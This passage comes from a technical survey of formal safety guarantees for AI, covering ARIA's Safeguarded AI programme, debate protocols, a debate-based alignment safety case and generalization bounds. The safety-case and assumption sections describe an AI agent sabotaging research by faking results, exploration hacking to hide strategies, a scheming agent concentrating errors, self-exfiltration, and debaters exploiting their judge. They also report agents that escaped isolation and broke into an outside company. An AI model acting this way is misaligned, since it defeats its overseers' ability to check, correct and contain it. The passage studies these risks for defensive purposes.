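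AI may also help to build the models. Language models can write probabilistic programs that describe a physical system, and human experts can audit those programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every way the system might cause harm. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit. The paper also expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

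Its last reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is close to Kosoy's defence of proofs. Making the beliefs explicit gives critics something definite to check, but it doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would learn how a particular application works and let another AI act only within agreed limits. Part of the programme was to create a common mathematical language for models, specifications and certificates, and software for using it. ARIA set aside £18 million for one organisation to adapt frontier models to the task. It also planned to fund applications, and hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using a safeguarded system in its real operations, in a field where full deployment would be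 worth billions of pounds.

The proposal also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that rival developers might rationally agree to use very powerful AI only behind such safeguards. This would require the safeguarded systems to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and the research to make unrestricted use safe within 15 years.

ARIA then funded 22 theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, as the project list in its *Safeguarded AI* shows. Together, the projects were to produce a roughly dissertation-length definition of the languages. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

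The goal of the grid project, SAGEflex, was to write safety specifications and a series of increasingly difficult test problems. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise grid frequency by adjusting their power use. Neither summary mentions a certificate or a limit on the probability of failure.

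By then ARIA had changed the plan. It cancelled the £18 million machine-learning project in November 2025, and Dalrymple explained why in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools. It later dropped the second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

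Ammann gives two reasons for the change in the plan of May 2026: AI had advanced faster than the programme's founders expected, and an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware and eventually physical control systems. It is due to end in late 2027. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

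This is a considerable retreat from the original question. In 2024 ARIA decided against funding verified software because AI researchers already regarded it as possible and valuable. It also noted that such work needs no separate world model, since the specification already contains the information about the program's surroundings that the proof relies on. The new projects may produce very useful software, but they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a power grid or a population well enough to certify an AI that acts on it. Ammann still intends to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

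### Cheaper proofs

The change of plan does address an old obstacle, the amount of labour verification takes. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for the cybersecurity projects. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components including seL4 held up when expert attackers tried to break into a helicopter's control system. But verification took so much labour that hardly anyone could use it on a large system.

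AI is making programs easier to verify. The same call describes a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean, which mathematicians also use. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann adds that a team used ordinary AI models to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a file always restores the original. A small checking program can confirm such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

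The benchmark supplied the specifications, however, and restoring the original file is an unusually clear goal. Ammann acknowledges that writing the right specification for a real system remains hard. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, which no proof checker can correct. If an AI drafts those too, its mistakes may be harder to notice than a failed proof. ARIA plans to have an independent team attack each verified product, because the product's builders may have specified the wrong property or overlooked a way to break in.

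For the grid controller, better AI could make it much easier to prove that the network's corrections are always large enough. Someone would still have to find out how often disturbances exceed 0.1 Hz and decide whether the controller may leave a district without heating to keep the frequency up.

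## From a theorem about debate to a safety argument

A meter can show whether a grid controller keeps a frequency within limits, but much of what AI companies want from their systems is harder to check. Somebody has to judge whether a research paper is sound or a long program is correct, and a system more capable than its judges could give answers they can't assess. Debate is a method for training such systems. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a weaker judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have sketched how a theorem about debate could help show that one particular system is safe to use. Their sketch is probably the fullest published example of a theorem used in a safety argument.

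### What a weak judge can settle

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A human judge can now settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the program.

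Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that this kind of narrowing is very powerful. One debater states what a computer's memory would contain halfway through a calculation, and the other picks the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, so a record of a million steps shrinks to a single step after 20 rounds. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real systems don't, and an honest debater might need far more computation than a dishonest one.

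*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest side. In one version of its protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work. Her opponent, Bob, names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however many steps the work has.

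People disagree, so another version treats human judgement as a matter of probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study she considers flawed. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This version also assumes that small changes in the raters' probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If no probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" can shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K². Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements, so a "constant" number can still be far more than anyone could collect. The protocol guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Holding the debate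 about 130 times and taking the majority result would raise that to 99%. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and someone may find much better ones.

The theorem applies only if a patient person could, in principle, check the whole written argument. It also takes human judgement as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions.

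### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step is a lot of work. In recursive debate, as in the code review, Alice breaks her claim into parts and the debaters pursue only one. This takes much less work, but it gives a dishonest debater a way to win.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers below it into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. To identify a false one, he would have to factor the number, a problem whose difficulty protects much of modern cryptography. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, which makes this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments also came up, unplanned, in experiments with human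 debaters.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice bets that his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply that his first estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, she wins an amount that depends on the size of the error.
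4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she has hardly anything to win.

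The theorem requires a condition called stability, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, so the stability parameter, ρ, is 4, however many studies there are. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so a proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000.

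The main result is that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at the game's equilibrium, which is roughly the point where neither debater could do better by changing strategy. This requires that she can break nearly every question into stable subclaims that she can answer. The share of questions where she can't must be at most ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate.

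That is a demanding condition. To get an error rate of 0.1% with ρ = 4 and five levels, Alice must fail on no more than one question in 20 million, and training must bring both debaters' payoffs within about one part in 20 million of the best possible. With ten subclaims at each level, the theorem's upper limit on Bob's work is above 10²⁶ calls to Alice's strategy, before multiplying by the length of the question and an unspecified constant. Complexity theorists would still call this efficient, because it grows only in proportion to the length of the question. Bob may need to do much less work than this, but the theorem doesn't show that he does.

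If Alice has no stable way to break down a question, Bob can win even when she is right. The protocol is then less useful, but it doesn't reward her for a false answer. The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training, so the judge can be wrong about any one of them.

In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error, which came from how the preprint defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected it. Ord and colleagues wanted risk estimates to include, among other doubts, the possibility of this kind of error in the calculation itself.

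Two debaters may not always be necessary. Classical theorems show that a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful prover, but the most important of them do not hold when the work relies on human judgement, so the 2023 protocol makes two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some single-prover methods to such work.

### The four claims of the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, in which it does work that would take a human one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and they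 reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives mostly honest answers, which here means correct ones.
3. Its error rate stays low while people use it.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

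| Claim | Support from theorems | Support from experiments | Support from neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at the game | Good debaters with limited computing power exist | A developer could observe that training has levelled off | That it levelled off at the best strategy |
| Mostly honest | Debate approximates an exhaustive argument, if stability holds | Debate helps judges in some settings | That real questions are stable and an exhaustive argument reaches the truth |
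| Honesty persists | Continued training limits the average loss, given a perfect training signal | None yet | That retraining works as planned in a real deployment |
| Errors are tolerable | Arithmetic, once somebody supplies the numbers | None yet | How many errors a disaster would take |

### Whether training produces honest debaters

The theorem shows that a good pair of debaters exists, but not that training will find them. As weak evidence that it might, Buhl and colleagues point out that games of this type can be solved quickly when all the strategies fit in a table, though a neural network's strategies don't.

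A developer can see when the debaters stop improving, but the cause may be exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce. A debater might never use a certain good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Its score would then level off, just as it would if the debater had reached its best. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap. They also say that their reason for treating it as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch".

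For the second claim, they imagine a procedure that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. This procedure has too many steps to run in practice. The theorem's role is to show that a debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, but somebody also has to show that the procedure's answers are true.

They might not be. Alice could use a word in one sense in her first subclaim and another in her second. Each subclaim could be true by itself, and a judge who saw only one wouldn't notice the trick. Some truths are hard to argue for step by step. An experienced researcher may know that a project won't work but be unable to say why. Judges also make mistakes. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit a bias that most people share.

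Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In the early successes, debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that these successes had not yet carried over to settings where debaters and judges had similar information. That matters because their research agent would differ from its judges mainly in ability.

Later experiments come closer to this situation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a weaker judge correctly label a stronger model's answers. The judge saw the problem and the answer either with no other input, with a single adviser, or with a debate in which it also saw a critic's position or argument.

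This may not survive training, because debaters can learn what persuades a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge, which was not trained further, supplied all the rewards. Debaters trained this way exploited the judge less than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate in mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge.

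*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises a more specific problem. It found that debate led people to correct their judgments but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. Each person judged only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. Buhl and colleagues plan to use a *simulated* human judge, because training needs more verdicts than people can give. If the result holds up, evidence that debate works on people would not show that it works on the models used to simulate them.

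In a 2025 study of scaling laws for oversight, researchers measured how often a weaker AI could oversee a stronger one in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a war game. For a given difference in playing strength, debate had the highest success rate. In all four games, the rate fell as the overseen system became stronger relative to its overseer. An error rate measured on today's agent would therefore probably be too low for a more capable successor.

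### How many errors the setting can absorb

An agent that was honest in training might stop being honest once people use it, either because it meets unfamiliar questions or because it behaved well only to get through training. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent while it is in use. Debaters argue about every answer and action, and the developer retrains the agent after every k decisions.

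With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions is then at most about k × √T times the worst loss from a single decision, ignoring a constant. If the developer retrains after every 100 decisions (k = 100), the bound is no help for the first 10,000 decisions, because it allows the worst loss on every one. Over a million decisions, it allows an average loss of a tenth of the worst. An imperfect judge adds a loss proportional to the number of decisions. AISI's research agenda notes that single errors can still occur, because the bound covers only the average.

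An error rate of 0.1% is acceptable only if a few errors cannot do great harm. Over a million answers, that rate means 1,000 errors. If each error independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster would be about 0.004%.

Buhl and colleagues call a setting with this property low-stakes. Because the agent might deliberately make errors where the judge can't catch them, they treat each error as the most harmful action available. The developer then has to work out how many bad actions sabotage would require, and show that the agent can't take that many in one run.

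Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires 40 bad ones. An error rate of 0.1% gives an average of ten errors per run. If errors were independent, the chance of 40 or more in a run would be below one in a trillion. But the theorem limits only the average. Over 1,000 runs it allows 10,000 errors, and if 250 runs had 40 errors each and the rest had none, a quarter of all runs could be sabotaged. The researchers call the step from error rate to sabotage risk straightforward, but a developer would need evidence about how errors cluster, because a scheming agent has a strong incentive to concentrate them in a few runs.

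Other precautions make sabotage harder. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. A separately trained checker debates each finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a false paper, five debates would let through one false paper in 100,000. Repeating the debate would not help if the checker missed the same subtle trick every time.

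Sabotage through false papers is only one of three dangers they identify. The agent could also hide malicious code in what it sends out or escape from the datacentre, and they don't work through either case. Escape looks like the hardest to fit into a low-stakes argument. AISI's agenda mentions automated AI research as an area where "a single error could allow self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. So whether the imagined setting is low-stakes depends heavily on the datacentre's security, which no theorem about debate covers.

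In a high-stakes setting, the argument fails because a single error can be a disaster and retraining comes too late to prevent it. Keeping the chance of any error below 1% over a million answers would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. With the same ρ and number of levels as before, the theorem would then require Alice to fail on no more than one question in two trillion.

Buhl and colleagues have two ideas for such settings, though they are far from confident in either. The system could debate several possible actions before taking any of them, or developers could find a way to produce the situations in which it would misbehave and train it on those. They think a low-stakes system might still be valuable if it helped with the research that later, more dangerous systems will need. But they say the safety argument isn't strong with current techniques, even for the low-stakes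 case.

### The objection from safety engineering

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries where failures can kill people have since adopted them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the name but leave out much of the practice. They list the debate sketch among their examples of the AI approach.

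Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI safety cases are written. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

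This applies only partly to the debate sketch. The sketch does depend on how the developer builds the system, because its central evidence is a theorem about a training method, and it also covers deployment. But it starts from a model already trained on large amounts of text, and doesn't address whether different data or a different design would have reduced the danger.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers begin by listing hazards, or possible sources of harm. Developers should remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. A hazard log would record every hazard and the developer's response, and a named person or body would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues give an example of the resulting argument as a diagram covering two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that could help with weapons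 of mass destruction. For each, the diagram links evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring to the claim that the developer has controlled that hazard.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop adding precautions when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They think the rule helps with catastrophes so severe that multiplying probability by severity gives an infinite risk. That seems doubtful, because no finite cost is disproportionate if the severity is infinite, so somebody still has to put a limit on the harm.

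Their proposals would change who has to deal with a gap and when, but wouldn't supply the missing numbers. Exploration hacking would go into the log before training began, and if the developer still had no guarantee against it when the agent was ready, a named person would have to accept that risk. Their example contains no probability of failure, and they expect many quantitative methods, including formal proof, to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks.

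## Checking whether a guarantee applies to a real system

An engineer who keeps a hazard log can also record a theorem's assumptions in it, because the guarantee may fail if any of them is false. Mathematicians state some assumptions in words and leave others implicit in the notation, so someone has to translate each symbol into a claim about the system and work out what observation would show that the claim is false.

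### Listing and testing the assumptions

Companies use AI judges, models that label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe, to decide which outputs to block. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, proved limits on the error rates of such judges. The lowest limit is 16.9%, for a judge with eight billion parameters on BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled pairs of prompts and responses. The theorem holds with 95% probability if the pairs are independent samples of what the judge will see in use. In practice this involves at least five assumptions:

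1. Users will send the same mix of prompts as in the sample. To check this, the developer can label 1,000 new pairs from actual use. If the true error rate were 16.9%, a count of 210 or more errors would turn up less than once in 1,000 such checks, so it would be strong evidence against the guarantee.
2. The monitored model will stay the same. Version records show whether anybody has updated it, altered its standing instructions or changed how it selects words. After any of these changes, somebody has to recalculate the limit.
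3. The pairs are independent. If the sample consisted of 30,000 prompts with ten almost identical responses to each, it would contain little more information than 30,000 pairs. A search for near-duplicates would reveal this.
4. The labels are correct. If 5% of them are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 21.9%.
5. Nobody trained the original judge on the same pairs before the researchers adapted it. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but a proper check would require a search of the original training data.

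The first assumption often fails. Plaut cites a study in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital. Attackers can also change the mix of prompts on purpose. One of the four collections Lamb and colleagues used consists of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so their theorem covers attacks of those kinds but not techniques invented later.

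Human input is harder to check than prompts. A developer can mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, or ask a second reviewer to repeat some of it. These checks reveal carelessness and disagreement, but not a mistake that nearly all reviewers make.

Theorems also assume that a system affects the world only through the channels in the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A proof about isolated agents would not have applied to those agents, and a risk estimate based on it could have been far too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack requires ten agents to misbehave together and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they act independently, the chance of an attack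 is one in 10²⁰, but if any agent that misbehaves can recruit the other nine, the chance is almost 10%.

| Assumption | What would show it false | Evidence for current systems |
|---|---|---|
| The data resemble deployment | A higher error rate on newly labelled cases from actual use | Pneumonia detectors did worse at other hospitals |
| The reward or specification is correct | Outcomes that score well but that users reject | Debaters learned to exploit the AI judge that rewarded them |
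| Training finds the solution the theorem describes | Further training finds a better strategy, or the system pursues a different goal in new situations | An agent trained to collect a coin in the game CoinRun had learned to run to the wall |
| Human input is reliable | Reviewers miss planted errors or reverse their verdicts when they have more time | Debate helped people correct their judgments in one experiment, but nobody can test advisors in unprecedented situations |
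| The system has no effects outside the modelled channels | Any message, file or network connection that the model leaves out | OpenAI's agents communicated and broke into an outside company |

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, doesn't need a test because it is almost certainly false for any realistic agent.

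### Generalization bounds for large neural networks

Lamb and colleagues calculated their limits from the same examples they used to train the judges. This would normally prove very little, because a model can memorise its training examples, but a generalization bound limits how much worse the model can do on new examples from the same source.

Suppose somebody chooses a model before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on n independent examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). Training instead picks a model from a set H after looking at the data. The chance that at least one model in H looks this much better than it is can be up to |H| times as large, where |H| is the number of models in the set. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

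true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for every model in H at once.

The delivery company might use its 738 mornings of data to test a rule for predicting clear roads. With δ at 5%, the formula adds 4.5 percentage points to the error of a single rule. If the company tries 1,000 rules on the same mornings and keeps the best, the formula adds 8.2 points.

A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can take 2^(16 billion) forms, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With a billion training examples, the formula adds about 2.4 to the training error rate. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Lowering the added term to 0.05 would take about 2.2 trillion examples. The network may still do well on new data. The bound is loose because it covers every network that training could have produced, including those that memorise everything.

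Researchers get better bounds by assigning each model a prior weight before seeing the data, with larger weights for models that have shorter descriptions. If a file of L bits is enough to reconstruct the model, L × ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the formula. This is the simplest case of a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The general version compares the prior with a posterior distribution over models.

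The file needs to contain only what training added. Lamb and colleagues start from an existing judge and, in the most extreme version, train only one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, they round each number to two bits and store one 16-bit scale for all of them, which makes 80 bits. With 792 examples, the simple formula adds about 19 percentage points. LoRA, the usual way to adapt such a judge, takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails. Even the smallest LoRA file adds 96 points with 300,000 examples. LoRA's bounds were vacuous in every case.

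On new BeaverTails examples, the compressed judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges. A company that insisted on a certificate of this kind would therefore be using a less accurate judge.

Compression can also help when developers choose a prompt by testing several. As *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains, the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length in tokens (words or parts of words). If the prior gives equal weight to all 100-token prompts and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a test on 500 examples gives a vacuous bound. A prior that favours some prompts can give a useful bound with the same data.

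### Bounds for whole language models

Certifying everything a language model learned in its original training is harder, because the file must describe the whole network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first useful bounds for such models, up to nearly a billion parameters, but the models had to be compressed so much that they produced poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used tokens instead of whole documents as data points. There are far more tokens than documents, so the models need less compression, and the method worked for a model with 70 billion parameters. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the proof bounds the error on each token given the text before it.

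*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improved the formula by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. In the paper's typical example, a model that has seen 20 tokens per parameter has an average loss of about 2 nats and can be described with three bits per parameter. The bound adds about 1.8 nats, which gives a guarantee of about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, and 3.8 nats corresponds to about 2%. That is still far better than guessing among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 11 nats.

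*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the description by recording how a model was trained instead of its final parameters. A student model proposes training examples from its own output, and a teacher model selects the ones the student will learn from. Anyone with the selections and the same random numbers can repeat the training and reconstruct the student. For models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, this description takes close to one bit per parameter. In the example from Finzi and colleagues, that would reduce the added term from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues found that their bounds improve as models grow and beat bounds based on rounding each parameter to four bits, even assuming the rounding does no damage. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. Producing the description itself would take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues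 calculate its length instead.

Companies also train language models on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first useful bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of parameters. Its method is to train a large adaptation of a four-billion-parameter model, then train a much smaller adaptation to imitate it. The small version keeps 84–97% of the large version's accuracy, and its description is on average almost 15,000 times shorter.

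| Work | What the bound covers | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, typical example | Average loss per token on text like the training text | At most about 3.8 nats | About 2 nats |
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries | 6–11 percentage points below the measured accuracy | Accuracy of the compressed model |
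| Lamb and colleagues, BeaverTails | Judges' error rate, with about 300,000 examples | At most 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |
| Lamb and colleagues, Egida | Judges' error rate on attempts to get around safeguards, with 792 examples | At most 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |

These bounds are much better than 2.4, but a risk analyst can often do as well with a much simpler method. If a developer sets some labelled examples aside and never trains on them, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, without compressing the model. Lamb and colleagues compared the two methods and found that, on their two smallest collections, setting aside about 10% of the examples was enough for the simpler one to give the tighter bound. They argue that their own method lets developers train on every example when labels are scarce, and shows why some models generalize better than others. The second reason matters more to a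 scientist than to somebody who only needs an error rate.

Zhu and colleagues show that when conditions change, a developer with labelled examples from the new setting can calculate a new bound for it. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the model's description, because nobody used those examples to choose the model. Without such labels, their guarantee doesn't extend to the new setting.

### Why a bound on prediction error is not a bound on harm

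A language model's loss measures how well the model predicts text, and accurate predictions can be harmful. For example, a model that can reproduce a recipe for a poison will have a lower loss on text that contains the recipe. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its loss on text written by people.

Rare failures also barely change an average loss. If a model behaves dangerously after a phrase that occurs once in a million tokens, and each occurrence adds 10 nats to the loss at one token, its average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. That is far too small to notice when the bound itself adds 0.7 or 1.8 nats.

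Lamb and colleagues bound a quantity closer to harm, the judge's error rate, but that rate weights false alarms and missed dangers equally. If 10% of a model's responses were harmful, a judge that approved every response would have an error rate of 10%, below the certified 16.9%. A developer could bound the share of harmful responses that the judge misses by applying the same theorem to a sample of harmful responses alone. Estimating risk would still require knowing how often the model produces harmful responses and how much damage each does.

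### When low reward error still gives high regret

The same problem with averages affects systems that learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict how much people will like an outcome. Developers can measure the reward model's average error on a test set, but a system trained to get the highest predicted reward may concentrate on the outcomes where the prediction is wrong.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and co-authors, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every possible situation and action. But however low the error is, some realistic distributions of test data still allow high regret. Penalties that keep the trained system close to its original behaviour do not, in general, remove the problem.

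An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true. A system can take action A, with a true reward of 0.9, or action B, with a true reward of 0. Action B makes up 0.1% of the test data. The reward model gives A the correct reward but gives B a reward of 1. Its average error is only 0.001, yet a system trained on it always chooses B and has a regret of 0.9. If the average error were below 0.0009, the reward model could not rank B above A. But if B made up only one in a million of the test cases, the average error would have to be below 0.0000009 to guarantee this.

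An analyst who wants to use a regret bound with a learned reward needs a limit on the worst error, not the average. If the learned reward values every possible policy to within η of its true value, the true regret exceeds the regret under the learned reward by at most 2η. Such a limit is difficult to get because some policies reach situations nobody has tested.

Thomas Kwa and co-authors studied the usual penalty more closely in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from the original model's. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their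 size increases.

Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a random response by more than t points is 1/t². One response in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. If such responses make up 1% of a system's output, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08. If instead 0.1% of its output consists of the one response in a trillion that is overrated by more than a million points, the reward rises by at least 1,000 points and the divergence is smaller, about 0.02. The user gains nothing from either change. If the chance were e^(−t), giving the same shares of output to the most overrated one in a million and one in a trillion responses would raise the reward by only about 0.14 and 0.03 points, so there would be little incentive to do so.

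Kwa and co-authors proved in general that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty does make the best policy more useful. They also measured several existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, and future systems may learn from rewards such as profits. Measurements of the tail are also least informative about its far end, where there are hardly any data.

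A quantilizer avoids this problem by instead limiting how much more likely any one response can become. In the example, the system makes the overrated responses 10,000 times as likely as before. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can make no response more than 100 times as likely, however large the error in its reward.

### Which solution training finds

Even with the right data and reward, training may produce a system other than the one in the theorem. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on the training data but calculate their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Most current alignment methods work by changing the training data. To know whether these methods work, developers would have to understand how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure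 determines its behaviour outside the training data.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope to build this understanding on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. The theory describes a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all the possible settings of a network's parameters. For each solution, the learner in effect calculates a score from n training examples:

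score ≈ n × (average loss) + λ × ln n.

A lower score means a higher posterior probability for the region around that solution. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's complexity and is low if many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well.

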